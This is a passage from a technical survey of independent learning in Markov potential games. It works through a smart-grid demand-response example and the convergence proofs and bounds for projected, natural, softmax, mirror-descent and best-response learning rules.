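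Supporters also point to applications, especially in energy. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* gives demand-response markets, in which consumers adjust their electricity use to prices, as a practical case with separate dynamics and a potential at each stage. Huang, Mu and Chen (2025) develop a model of this kind in *Private Markovian Equilibrium in Stackelberg Markov Games for Smart Grid Demand Response*. Each user has a battery and decides at every stage how much electricity to buy and how much to consume, with the battery storing or supplying the difference. The price rises in proportion to total demand and falls when wind and solar output is high. That output changes randomly and does not depend on what users do. Users see it and their own battery level, but not the battery levels of others.

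We can check that this model has a potential. At a given level of wind and solar output, the price is P = A·(d₁ + … + dₙ) + B, where dᵢ is the amount that user i buys. User i's payoff is θᵢcᵢ − P·dᵢ, where cᵢ is its consumption and θᵢ is what a unit of consumption is worth to it. The function

φ = Σ θᵢcᵢ − B Σ dᵢ − A (Σ dᵢ² + Σ dᵢdⱼ),

with the last sum running over pairs of different users, changes by exactly user i's gain when user i alone changes its purchase or consumption. Take two users who buy 1 and 2 units, with A = 1 and B = 0. The price is 3, and user 1 pays 3. If user 1 buys a second unit, the price rises to 4 and user 1 pays 8, which is 5 more. The last term of φ goes from −(1 + 4 + 2) = −7 to −(4 + 4 + 4) = −12, which is also a change of 5. Each battery responds only to its owner, the weather responds to nobody, and no user can react to another's battery. The sum of φ over the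 stages is therefore a potential for the whole game.

Huang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium without randomisation exists and that an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time. They simulate up to 50 users with real data, whereas earlier studies usually had no more than five. Their model directly addresses the complaint about missing examples, since its users have different tastes and batteries and compete for cheap electricity.

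However, the answer depends on the price being linear. Suppose users can vary their purchases continuously and the price is a general function P(D) of total demand D. The cross-derivative of user i's bill with respect to dᵢ and dⱼ is then P′(D) + P″(D)dᵢ, and that of user j's bill is P′(D) + P″(D)dⱼ. These are equal for all purchases only if P″ is zero, so even the one-stage game has no exact potential if the price rises more and more steeply as the grid approaches its capacity.

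## Why independent policy gradient converges

Every Markov potential game has a Nash policy, and Leonardos and colleagues prove that players can find one without knowing the potential if each follows the gradient of its own value and ignores the others. Their proof is the gradient argument for one-shot potential games with one step replaced. The one-shot argument relies on values being linear in a player's own probabilities, which is not true in a stochastic game. The proof instead uses gradient domination, the property that lets policy gradient work in a Markov decision process.

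### The algorithm

Each player i keeps a table of its probabilities πᵢ(a | s), one for every state and action. In every round, all players update their tables at the same time:

πᵢ ← projection of (πᵢ + η∇ᵢVᵢ(μ; π)).

Here μ is the distribution of the starting state, η is the step size, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to player i's own probabilities. The projection maps the result back to valid probabilities, as before.

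As in the one-player case, the entry of player i's gradient for action a in state s is N(s) × Qᵢ(s, a), the discounted number of visits to s times the value of taking a there once. Both factors now depend on everyone's policies, and Qᵢ averages over the others' actions. Player i does not need the potential or anyone else's payoffs or gradients. The results in this section assume that each player knows its own gradient exactly. Players who must estimate it from experience need many more rounds.

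### Separate steps add up to one step on the potential

In a Markov potential game, player i's value and the potential have the same partial derivatives with respect to player i's own action probabilities. Concatenating the players' gradients therefore gives the full gradient of Φ_μ, the potential averaged over starting states.

Projecting each player's table separately also gives the same result as projecting all the tables jointly. The joint projection is the valid profile with the smallest squared distance from the unprojected one. That squared distance is a sum with one term per player, and no player's choice restricts another's, so each player can minimise its own term alone. The argument would fail if a shared constraint linked the policies, such as a cap on total use of a resource. Etesami (2026) reports in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential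 Games* that Jordan and co-authors developed a different update for such games.

So each round is exactly one step of projected gradient ascent on Φ_μ. For such steps to raise Φ_μ reliably, its gradient must not change too fast. Leonardos and colleagues show that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, with

L = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³,

where n is the number of players, A is the largest number of actions any player has, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The three factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from the length of the game. L limits the second derivative of a value, which describes the joint effect of two small changes in behaviour. Each change can act at any stage, and the payoffs it alters can come at any later stage, so the calculation sums over the length of play three times. The factor n arises because each player's slope depends on every player's policy.

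The γ in the numerator is a mistake, because at γ = 0 the formula would give L = 0, although slopes do change in a one-shot game. *Gradient play in stochastic games* uses a constant without the γ, which makes a difference of 1 per cent at γ = 0.99. A bigger concern is that L is a worst-case bound. For the fishery in the first section, with γ = 0.9 and payoffs of up to 3, the formula gives 10,800, but the second derivative never exceeds 7.2 in any direction.

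The rest of this step is the same as in a one-shot game. Let π and π⁺ be the profiles before and after a round. With step size 1/L, each round raises Φ_μ by at least (L/2)‖π⁺ − π‖², so the moves must become short. When a move is short, the potential is nearly flat in every direction the players could take.

### Why a flat spot is a Nash policy

Suppose player i changes its policy and the others do not. At each stage, we take the current payoff plus γ times the old value of the next state, and subtract the old value of the current state. When we discount these differences and add them up, all the old values cancel except that of the starting state, so the sum is the new value minus the old one.

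Let hᵢ(s) be the highest Qᵢ(s, a) minus Vᵢ(s), the most that player i can gain in state s by one switch of action. It is never negative, because Vᵢ(s) is an average of the numbers Qᵢ(s, a). If N*(s) counts the visits to s after player i adopts its best reply, the cancellation gives

gain from the best reply ≤ Σ N*(s) hᵢ(s).

The largest gain that the gradient predicts for any change of player i's policy is Σ N(s) hᵢ(s), where N(s) counts visits to state s under the current policy. The true gain from the best reply is at most the same sum with N(s) replaced by N*(s), the visits under the best reply. It is therefore at most the predicted gain times the largest ratio N*(s)/N(s). This property is called gradient domination, and it implies that if the gradient predicts no gain, player i cannot gain by switching to any other policy.

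The fishery illustrates the inequality. At γ = 0.9, a fisher who makes the heavy catch half the time has a value of 17.24 from a full stock, 2.76 below the optimum. The slope of the value with respect to this probability is −3.805, so lowering the probability from ½ to 0 has a predicted gain of 1.90. The discounted number of visits to the full state is 10 under the optimal policy and 6.90 under the current one, a ratio of 1.45. The bound is therefore 1.90 × 1.45 = 2.76, which equals the actual gap because the fisher has a choice in only one state.

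The ratio is harmless only if the current policy visits every state. Suppose a player can stop at once for a payoff of 1 or move to a second room for a payoff of 0. In the second room, one action pays 10 and another pays 0, and then the game ends. The current policy is to stop in the first room and choose the action that pays 0 in the second. Under this policy, moving on has a value of 0, and the gradient for the second room is zero because play never gets there. The policy is therefore a stationary point worth 1, while the best policy, with a discount factor of 0.9, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

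Starting play in the second room 1 per cent of the time removes the flat spot, but the slope is faint. It predicts a gain of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, when the best policy would gain 8.02. The proof measures this problem with the distribution mismatch coefficient

D = the largest value of (1 − γ)N(s)/μ(s) over all states and policies.

The factor 1 − γ turns visit counts into shares that sum to 1. N(s) is at least μ(s), the probability that play starts in s, so the ratio N*(s)/N(s) is at most D/(1 − γ). If play starts in every state with equal probability, D is at most the number of states. If some reachable state has starting probability zero, D is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound.

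Gradient domination holds for each player when the others' policies are fixed, but not for the potential as a whole. Every stationary point is therefore optimal in a one-player process, but with several players it is only guaranteed to be a Nash policy. For example, the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes is a stationary point where the potential is 4/3, although the potential reaches 2 elsewhere.

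*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that this link between flat spots and equilibria holds without a potential. In any stochastic game where every policy visits every state, a profile is a Nash policy exactly when no player can improve by following their own gradient. But without a potential, the players may never reach such a profile. In the game with the lamp and two switches, flipping with probability ½ is a flat spot for both players, and gradient steps spiral away from it.

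### How many rounds it takes

To reach an ε-Nash policy, the players need a round in which the joint move is shorter than about ε(1 − γ)/(2LD√S), where S is the number of states. The factor √S appears because two policies of one player can be that far apart, up to a constant. Every round with a longer move raises the potential by at least ε²(1 − γ)²/(8LD²S). If R is the difference between the potential's highest and lowest values, there can be only so many of these rounds. Inserting L gives the bound of Leonardos and colleagues:

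T = 16nγASD²R/((1 − γ)⁵ε²), with step size η = (1 − γ)³/(2nγA).

At least one of the policy profiles in the first T rounds is an ε-Nash policy. Three of the five factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound on T come from the smoothness constant L, and the other two come from gradient domination.

The bound grows only linearly with the number of players. *Gradient play in stochastic games* derives a similar bound with the sum of the players' action counts in place of nA. Eight players with four actions each have 32 actions in total but 4⁸ = 65,536 joint actions, all of which a single learner controlling all eight players would have to consider.

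The bound is otherwise very large. With 8 players, 4 actions, 2 states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed step size is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and T is about 10¹⁵ times D²R. At a million rounds per second, 10¹⁵ rounds take about 32 years. The full bound is larger still if a single player can change its own payoff by 1 at every stage, because R is then at least 100 and D is always at least 1. The discount factor accounts for most of this size. At γ = 0.9, the multiplier of D²R falls to about 10¹⁰. The target ε = 0.1 is also strict, since values can be as large as 100 at γ = 0.99, and setting ε = 1 reduces the bound by a factor of 100.

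The factor does not appear when payoffs are undiscounted. Etesami reports that Cheng and co-authors extended the method to players who care about their long-run average payoff, and that it still needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

The proof also covers weighted potentials, since a weight on a player's gains acts like a different step size for that player. For ordinal potentials, Leonardos and colleagues claim convergence in the limit, without a rate, but this claim needs a further argument. They reason that the players end up where the ordinal potential is flat, and a flat point need not be an equilibrium. For example, the cube of an exact potential is an ordinal potential, and its slope is zero wherever the exact potential is zero, whether or not the players could do better. The players' joint step is also no longer a gradient step on the ordinal potential.

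### The congestion experiment

Leonardos and colleagues tested the algorithm on the game whose numbers appear above. At every stage, each of eight players chooses one of four facilities, A to D. A player at facility k earns a weight w_k times the number of players there, and the weights rise from A to D, so everyone would like to crowd into D. If more than four players choose the same facility, the game moves from a "safe" state to a "distancing" state, which lowers every player's payoff by a large constant. It returns to the safe state only when no facility has more than two players.

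The players estimated their gradients from batches of 20 runs of 20 stages each. They used a step size of 0.0001, more than 6,000 times the one for which convergence is guaranteed. In a second version, each player drew its own step size between 0.00005 and 0.0005. In all ten training runs of both versions, the players learned to split four and four between C and D in the safe state and to spread out two to a facility in the distancing state. Learning was faster in the second version because some of the step sizes were larger. With a step size of 0.001, learning did not converge consistently.

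The result is consistent with a conservative bound, but it does not test the theorem, because the game is not an exact Markov potential game. Each state is a congestion game and has a potential, but the players' actions change the state, and the game fails the four-cycle test. In one counterexample, six players have fixed policies. In the safe state, three of them go to D, two to C and one to B, and in the distancing state all six go to D. Player 1 switches between C and D in the safe state and player 2 between A and D, while in the distancing state player 1 always goes to D and player 2 to A. Only when both choose D in the safe state do five players share a facility. The game then moves permanently to the distancing state, where player 1 earns 7w_D − w_A more than player 2 at every stage. The players' gains around the cycle sum to γ(7w_D − w_A)/(1 − γ) in absolute value, but an exact potential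 would require them to sum to zero.

The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can work outside the class of games in the proof. Leonardos and colleagues intended only one of their variants, with a different penalty for each facility, to test this. In that variant the players needed more rounds but reached the same policy. The method also converged with 16 players and five facilities, and when the state sometimes changed at random. With more randomness, the players stayed at an approximate equilibrium for a long time before settling.

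The short runs may also help explain why such large steps worked. At γ = 0.99, the first 20 stages carry only 18 per cent of the discounted weight, so gradients estimated from them are smaller than those in the theorem.

### Learning faster in rarely visited states

The factor N(s) in the gradient slows learning in states that the current policies seldom visit, as in the example with the second room. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, remove it. Each player updates its probabilities in every state s by

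πᵢ(· | s) ← projection of (πᵢ(· | s) + ηQᵢ(s, ·)).

N(s) is the same for all players because they share the state, so leaving it out changes the size of each state's part of the potential's gradient but not its direction. The joint step is no longer a gradient step on the potential, though, so the smoothness argument does not apply. Ding and colleagues split the change in the potential into the gains each player would make by changing alone and cross terms for pairs of players who change together. They show that for small enough steps the individual gains outweigh the cross terms.

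They bound the Nash regret, which here means the largest gain available to any player, averaged over the rounds. Two ways of handling the cross terms give two bounds. One needs a step size proportional to 1/√T, where T is the planned number of rounds, and the other uses a step size that does not depend on T. In the table, κ is a version of D that compares visits with the most favourable distribution instead of with μ, and it is never larger than D or S. The table omits constant factors.

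| Result | Rounds to reach an ε-Nash policy |
|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | nASD²R/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) |
| Ding and colleagues, step proportional to 1/√T | n²A²κ²R/((1 − γ)⁹ε⁴) |
| Ding and colleagues, step independent of T | nA·min(D, S)⁴R/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Ding and colleagues, identical payoffs | nAκ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

The bounds of Ding and colleagues no longer have the number of states S as a factor, which matters in large games. With a million states and D = 10, SD² is 10⁸ and D⁴ is 10⁴. In the small congestion game, however, their bound for the step size that does not depend on T is worse than the bound of Leonardos and colleagues, because it has an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ). The clearest improvement is for players with identical payoffs. With the same 8 players, 4 actions, 2 states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, and with D = κ = 2 and R = 100, the bound falls from about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ rounds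 to about 6 × 10¹¹, ignoring constants. Ding and colleagues leave open whether a single bound can combine the advantages of both results in general Markov potential games.

They also ran their rule on a congestion game of the same kind, where it converged quickly with a step size of 0.002, while the original method needed 0.0001. The step sizes are not directly comparable because the original gradient already contains N(s), which can reach 100 at γ = 0.99. The new rule helps most in rarely visited states.

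All these bounds contain some form of the mismatch coefficient, which Etesami warns can grow prohibitively with the number of states. His own bounds avoid the coefficient, but they apply to a different learning rule.

### Which equilibria attract the players

A strict equilibrium is one in which every change of policy by a single player lowers that player's value. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that the strict equilibria of a Markov potential game are exactly the strict local maxima of the potential. At a strict equilibrium, no player randomises, and switching to an unused action would lower that player's value. Moving probability towards unused actions therefore lowers the potential in proportion to the distance moved. For small moves, this loss outweighs any gain from players changing together, which grows only with the square of the distance.

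At a fully mixed equilibrium, every player uses every action in every state. Each player must then be indifferent between all its actions, so no player can change the potential alone. Unless the potential is constant, some group of players can raise it by changing together, and the equilibrium is a saddle. In the battle of the sexes, with p and q the probabilities that players 1 and 2 go to the concert,

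Φ = 4/3 + 3(p − ⅔)(q − ⅓).

Starting from the mixed equilibrium, Φ rises by 0.03 if both players raise their probabilities by 0.1, and falls by 0.03 if one raises theirs and the other lowers theirs by 0.1.

Policy gradient can still converge to a saddle from some starting points, such as p = q = ½ in this game. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether almost all starting points in a Markov potential game lead to equilibria without randomisation. The theorem on saddles does not cover equilibria in which players randomise only in some states or only among some of their actions.

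Players who start close enough to a strict equilibrium reach it exactly, in finitely many rounds, even in games without a potential. If Δ is the smallest loss from a wrong action, multiplied by N(s) for the state where it occurs, gradient steps move probability onto the right actions at a rate of at least ηΔ/4 per round. Convergence is guaranteed only from a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but it can occur from a much larger one. *Gradient play in stochastic games* simulates a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state shows, with some error, whether both players cooperated in the previous stage. In one strict equilibrium, players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Players who began by cooperating with a random probability between 0.6 and 1 after a good signal, and never after a bad one, reached this equilibrium in 48 per cent of trials when the signal was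 wrong 10 per cent of the time, and in 77 per cent when it was wrong 1 per cent of the time.

### One good round and one equilibrium

The bound of Leonardos and colleagues guarantees that at least one of the first T rounds is good, but not that the last one is. In the battle of the sexes, suppose the players start at p = 0.5 and q = 0.51 and use a step size of 0.02. At first, one of them could gain 0.27 by deviating. The players drift towards the saddle, and by about round 65 neither could gain more than 0.06. They then drift away from it, and by about round 140 player 2 could gain 0.33 by always going to the concert. After about 175 rounds both players always go to the concert, and neither can gain by deviating. The potential rises the whole time, even though the largest gain from deviating falls, rises and falls again.

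Independent learning does not give players enough information to stop at a good round. A player can tell from its own gradient that it has little left to gain, but not whether the same is true of the others.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* strengthens the guarantee in two ways. It bounds the average of the squared gains over all T rounds, so there is a probability of at least ⅔ that no player could gain more than √3 times ε in a round picked at random. It also proves that the largest available gain tends to zero, so the players eventually stay close to equilibrium. It gives no rate for this, and the policies could still keep moving among equilibria of equal potential.

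The equilibrium the players approach depends on where they start. In another simulation in the same paper, two players each choose which of two networks to join, and each choice fails with a small probability. Both earn 2 when they are together in the first network, 1 when they are together in the second, and nothing when they are apart. Although their interests are identical, the game has 13 strict equilibria, and runs from different random starts reached different equilibria with different total payoffs. In every run, the total payoff rose throughout, and the players stopped at the first local maximum they reached. A single learner controlling both players could find the best joint policy.

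## Natural gradient, mirror descent and best-response rules

Projected gradient ascent moves each player's probabilities directly and then maps them back to valid ones. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, consider this projection too costly for most practical uses. Learning programs more often keep a score θ(s, a) for every action in every state and compute the probabilities with the softmax formula

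π(a | s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ(s, b)),

with the sum running over all actions b. Any scores give valid probabilities, so no projection is necessary. The slope of player i's value in θ(s, a), however, is

N(s) πᵢ(a | s) (Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)).

The last factor is the action's advantage, which is how much better it is on average to take the action once than to follow the current policy. The slope shrinks if the players seldom visit the state or if the player seldom takes the action. A good action with a tiny probability therefore gains probability very slowly.

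### A multiplicative update

The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring a step by how much it changes behaviour instead of how much it changes the scores. Technically, each player multiplies its gradient by the inverse of its Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the action probabilities respond to each score. The factors N(s) and πᵢ(a | s) then cancel. Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, write the resulting rule as

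πᵢ(a | s) ← πᵢ(a | s) exp(η(Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s))/(1 − γ)) / Zᵢ(s),

where Zᵢ(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Game theorists know this rule as multiplicative weights.

In the battle of the sexes, suppose both players go to the concert with probability ½ and η/(1 − γ) is 1. Player 1 expects a payoff of 1 from the concert, 0.5 from the match and 0.75 on average, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.25. Player 1's new weights are 0.5 × e^0.25 = 0.642 and 0.5 × e^−0.25 = 0.389. Dividing by their sum gives player 1 a probability of 0.62 for the concert. Player 2's advantages have the opposite signs, so player 2's probability falls to 0.38. The potential rises from 1.25 to about 1.33.

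In each round, the logarithm of the odds between two actions changes by the step size times their current payoff difference, so the odds depend on the payoff differences from all past rounds. If one action has trailed another by a total payoff of 20, it must then lead by a total of 20 before the two are equally likely again.

### Convergence without a rate

Fox and colleagues prove that if all players use this rule with a small constant step size, their policies converge to a Nash policy in the last iterate. For projected gradient, Leonardos and colleagues prove only that at least one of the first T rounds gives an approximate Nash policy.

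Because the players randomise independently, the joint Fisher matrix has one block per player. Each player can invert its own block, so the players' separate steps add up to one natural gradient step on the potential. The proof then bounds how fast the potential's gradient can change, measuring distance with weights N(s)πᵢ(a | s) that match the rule. For η below (1 − γ)³/(27n²A²M), where n is the number of players, A the largest number of actions and M a mismatch coefficient, the potential rises in every round until the policies stop changing. Because the potential is bounded, the policies approach the fixed points of the rule, where every action has either zero advantage or zero probability.

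Some of these fixed points are not equilibria. Every profile without randomisation is a fixed point, including the couple's evening apart, because the rule multiplies probabilities and therefore leaves a probability of zero unchanged. But if the policies converge from a start where every action has positive probability, the limit is a Nash policy. Otherwise, some action would have a positive advantage at the limit while its probability shrank to zero. Near the limit, though, Z is close to 1 and the exponential factor for this action is above 1, so the rule would raise its probability in every round.

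The last step assumes that the fixed points are isolated, meaning that none has others arbitrarily close to it. The title's "always" omits this assumption. It can fail when a player has two interchangeable actions, because every way of dividing probability between them can be a fixed point.

The argument gives no convergence rate because it doesn't bound how small the probability of a good action can become before it starts to grow. In each round, the potential rises in proportion to that probability, so play can stay near a bad fixed point for a very long time. Fox and colleagues leave rates to later work.

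Natural gradient was much faster than projected gradient in experiments. Four players travelled through a small network, earning less on a road when more of them used it. Natural gradient took about 50 rounds to settle and projected gradient about 2,000. Natural gradient needed fewer than 100 rounds with eight players, while projected gradient had not settled after 3,000 rounds with five or more. In the congestion game with facilities A to D, the step size was 0.0001, more than two million times the proven limit.

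The network game is also not strictly a Markov potential game, although Fox and colleagues present it as one. Their potential treats the other players' routes as independent of player i's choices, but the policies in the experiment can depend on everyone's position. Suppose player 2 joins player 3 on a road only if player 1 has taken the upper junction. Player 1's choice of junction then affects player 2's payoff through player 2's reaction, and the gains around a four-cycle no longer cancel.

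### Bad corners and the log barrier

Zhang and colleagues measure the risk of a stall with a number c. For each state and player, they add up the probabilities of the player's actions that are best against the others' current policies, and c is the smallest of these totals. Under their inequality, the largest gain from deviating is at most the size of the softmax gradient times a factor proportional to 1/c. At a stationary point, c is 1 if the profile is a Nash policy and 0 if it is not. When c is close to 0, the gradient can be nearly zero even though a player could still gain a lot by deviating.

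Suppose one of two actions in a one-shot game has a payoff 1 higher than the other but is played with a probability of only 0.001. With a step size of 0.1, projected gradient raises that probability to one half in 10 rounds, natural gradient in about 70, and ordinary softmax gradient in about 5,000.

In a one-shot choice with a fixed environment, natural gradient never lowers the probability of the best action, so c cannot fall. With several learners, an action may lose nearly all its probability while the others' play makes it poor, then become the best action when their play changes. Zhang and colleagues show this in a game with identical payoffs where one player has three actions and the other has two. Both players started by playing uniformly at random. Natural gradient was stuck from about round 100 to round 400, with c and the gradient close to zero even though a clear gain was still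 available. Ordinary softmax gradient stalled in the same way when it ran for longer.

The rates for both rules therefore depend on the smallest value of c during the run, which is not known in advance. Even with a single decision-maker and a uniform start, c can be exponentially small in the number of states. The rates also assume that stationary points are isolated.

A log barrier removes both problems. Each player adds the term λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s), summed over all states and actions, to its own value, so its penalty grows as any probability approaches zero. The term depends only on the player's own policy, so adding every player's term to the original potential gives a potential for the new game. Zhang and colleagues deliberately do not weight the term by visits to each state, because one player's behaviour would then alter the others' penalties, and players would need to know each other's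 policies.

At a flat spot of the new objective, the slope in every score is zero:

N(s) πᵢ(a | s) (Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)) + λ − λAπᵢ(a | s) = 0.

If an action has a positive advantage, dividing by the action's probability shows that N(s) times the advantage is below λA. Summing this bound over states shows that no player can gain more than λAM by deviating, where M is now the inverse of the smallest share of visits that any policy gives to any state. Setting λ = ε/(AM) therefore makes the stationary point an ε-Nash policy.

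The barrier also speeds up learning near a corner. If the better action in the example above starts at a probability of one in a million, ordinary softmax gradient needs about 5 million rounds to reach even odds. With λ = 0.003, the value in the experiment, it needs about 13,000. But the barrier adds a small permanent bias, so the players stop near an equilibrium rather than at one. Natural gradient with the barrier also becomes numerically unstable when a probability is small, because its update contains 1/π. Zhang and colleagues had to cap each change in the experiment for this reason.

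### A faster rate when one action is clearly best

The rates so far grow with 1/ε². In a single-player decision process, natural gradient needs only on the order of 1/ε rounds, and Sun and colleagues proved in 2023 that it can do the same in Markov potential games. The usual proofs show that a round raises the potential by at least a constant times the square of the largest available gain, so if the gain is 0.01, the guaranteed rise is proportional to 0.0001. Sun and colleagues show that the rise is proportional to the gain itself, as long as each player's best action is better than the second best by at least some δ.

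In a one-shot game, one update gives a player at least the fraction

1 − 1/(c(e^(ηδ) − 1) + 1)

of what a full switch to the best action would gain. With c = ½, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.25, this fraction is 1.25 per cent. The potential can rise only by a limited total, so the sum of the gains over all rounds is limited too, and their average falls in proportion to 1/T.

The assumption on δ is strong. In the battle of the sexes, player 1's gap is |3q − 1| and player 2's is |3p − 2|. Both are at least 1 when the couple always go to the concert, but both are zero at the mixed equilibrium. The gap can also come close to zero when a player's best action changes on the way to a good equilibrium. Sun and colleagues therefore assume only that the gap converges to a positive limit. Their rate then applies after some finite number of rounds, which they do not bound. In their test with three players and random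 identical payoffs, the gap settled at a positive value.

Entropy, which rewards randomness, is a more popular penalty than the log barrier. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, prove that with this penalty the error shrinks by a constant factor per round in any one-shot game, potential or not. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the result requires an entropy weight above twice the total number of actions of all players. For two players with two actions each, the weight must exceed 8, and no action has a probability above about 0.53 at the resulting equilibrium. The players hardly respond to their payoffs, so this equilibrium gives little information about a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

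### Mirror descent and the number of players

*Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) treats natural gradient and the rule of Ding and colleagues as two cases of one method. In each state, each player chooses the new probabilities that maximise the expected Q-value minus a penalty for moving away from the old ones. If the penalty is the squared distance, this gives projected ascent on Q, the rule of Ding and colleagues. The multiplicative update of natural gradient comes from using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are.

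The choice of penalty affects how the bound grows with the number of players. Each player computes its step as though the other players' policies were fixed, so the proof must limit the error from all the policies changing at the same time. If 100 players each raise the probability of an action from 0.50 to 0.51, adding up the separate changes shows only that the probability of any joint event changes by at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is true of any probability. The KL divergences of independent players also add up, but the change in probability is at most the square root of half their sum. Each divergence here is about 0.0002, so the limit is √(0.02/2) = 0.1. The KL version can therefore take larger steps, and its bound grows with √n instead of n.

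Alatur and colleagues bound the number of rounds by

288b²κΣAᵢ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for squared distance and 12b²κ√n/((1 − γ)⁴cε²) for KL divergence,

where Aᵢ is player i's number of actions, b the largest size of the stage potential and κ the mismatch coefficient of Ding and colleagues. They assume that the potential for the whole game is a discounted sum of some function of states and actions, which is narrower than the definition of Leonardos and colleagues. For 100 players with 10 actions each, the two numerical factors are 288,000 and 120/c.

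The second bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of actions, but it still depends on it indirectly through c. If a player starts with equal probabilities and has one best action, c is at most 1/10 in this example, so 120/c is at least 1,200. A value of 1,200 would still be 240 times better, but c may fall much further during learning. Alatur and colleagues also assume that fixed points are isolated, and they leave open whether either condition can be removed.

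### Taking turns

In a one-shot potential game, players who improve one at a time must stop, because each change raises the potential. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, apply the same argument to whole policies instead of actions. Their algorithm, Nash-CA, is for games with a fixed number of stages H. Each player in turn learns a nearly optimal policy by playing many episodes while the others hold their policies fixed, which makes the player's problem an ordinary Markov decision process. If the largest estimated gain exceeds ε/2, only the player with that gain adopts its new policy, and the procedure repeats. Otherwise it stops at an ε-Nash policy.

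Even with estimation errors, each switch raises the potential by at least ε/4, so there are at most 4Φ_max/ε switches, where Φ_max is the potential's range. This range is at most nH when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so eight players with ten stages and ε = 1 need at most 320 switches. Each round of learning takes on the order of H³SΣAᵢ/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, so the total is on the order of Φ_max·H³SΣAᵢ/ε³ episodes.

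The method has advantages over gradient rules. It finds a deterministic policy, does not depend on the starting probabilities, and avoids the mismatch coefficient because each learner explores deliberately. Its bound improves on the 1/ε⁶ that Song and colleagues cite for learning from samples by policy gradient. But the players must agree on an order, keep their policies fixed while others learn, and compare their gains, so they are no longer independent learners. If everyone with a profitable new policy switched at once, they could keep reacting to each other's changes without settling, as the couple did. Etesami, as well as Guo and colleagues, studies related rules for games that are only nearly potential games.

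### Replying to past play

In fictitious play, every player replies to the frequencies of the others' past actions, and the players don't have to take turns. In one-shot games, these frequencies converge to equilibrium if the game is zero-sum with two players, or if all players have identical payoffs (*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, 2021). In a stochastic game, the best reply also depends on the future, which Baudin and Laraki account for with Shapley's tables in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics* (2021). The players keep the frequencies of past actions in each state and an estimate u(s) of the value of play from each state s. In the current state, each player chooses a best reply in the table built from u. The estimates then move towards the payoffs that these tables give at the current frequencies.

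With identical payoffs, the frequencies converge to the set of stationary Nash policies if play can reach every state from every other in a fixed number of stages, whatever the players do. Each best reply raises the common payoff in the table, apart from an error that arises because the players move simultaneously. At round k, a new observation changes a frequency by about 1/k, so the error is of order 1/k². These errors have a finite sum, so they can offset only a finite amount of progress. The estimates u change no faster than the frequencies, so the nearly monotone rise continues from one table to the next.

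Players can do badly even when the frequencies of their choices converge. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine, two players earn 1 only when their choices differ, but they always choose alike. The estimated payoff would approach ½ per round, while the players earn 0.

Baudin and Laraki also study a continuous-time version, best-response dynamics, in which the frequencies move steadily towards the current best replies. It converges when players have identical payoffs, and also in zero-sum games if the estimates of future payoffs change more and more slowly. Gradient steps, by contrast, spiral away from equilibrium in the lamp game. The proofs do not cover all Markov potential games, because players whose payoffs differ have different estimates of future payoffs, and the dummy terms in those estimates can affect their best replies.

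These players must observe each other's actions and know the payoff and transition tables. Baudin and Laraki suggest that players could estimate the transitions by occasionally exploring. Baudin and Laraki know of no convergence rate for identical payoffs, even in one-shot games.

### Long-run average payoffs

When players care about their average payoff per stage, a single action usually has no effect on the average, so the Q-values need a new definition. An action's differential Q-value is the sum of the differences between the payoffs from that action onward and the long-run average. In the fishery, moderate fishing earns an average of 2 per year. One heavy catch earns 3 and then 0 before the stock recovers, for a total of 3 over two years instead of 4, so its differential value is 1 lower than that of moderate fishing. This definition uses one average for the whole game, so it works only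 if the average does not depend on where play starts, which rules out games like the Big Match.

According to Etesami, Cheng and co-authors' 1/ε² bound for projected gradient in this setting also applies to a version of the Q-based rule and natural gradient, if players know their gradients or differential Q-values exactly. When players estimate their gradients from samples, projected gradient needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

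### Information and rates

The gradient rules in this section require the least coordination, since all players update their policies simultaneously and never exchange them. But the proofs assume that each player knows its exact gradient or Q-values, which are averaged over the other players' actions. Natural gradient and mirror descent need these values in every state, including states that play rarely reaches. Every player must also keep its step size below a limit that depends on the number of players and the size of the potential.

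The table omits constant and logarithmic factors. Here b is the size or range of the stage potential, and c is the smallest probability of best actions during the run.

| Rule | Main assumptions beyond a potential | Information each player needs | Rounds to an ε-Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, Fox and colleagues | isolated fixed points | own exact advantages | converges, no rate |
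| Softmax gradient, Zhang and colleagues | isolated stationary points | own exact gradient | nAbM²/((1 − γ)⁴c²ε²) |
| Natural gradient, Zhang and colleagues | isolated stationary points | own exact advantages | nb²M/((1 − γ)³cε²) |
| Softmax gradient with log barrier, Zhang and colleagues | every policy visits every state | own exact gradient | nA²bM²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Natural gradient with log barrier, Zhang and colleagues | every policy visits every state | own exact advantages and visit frequencies | nAbM²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
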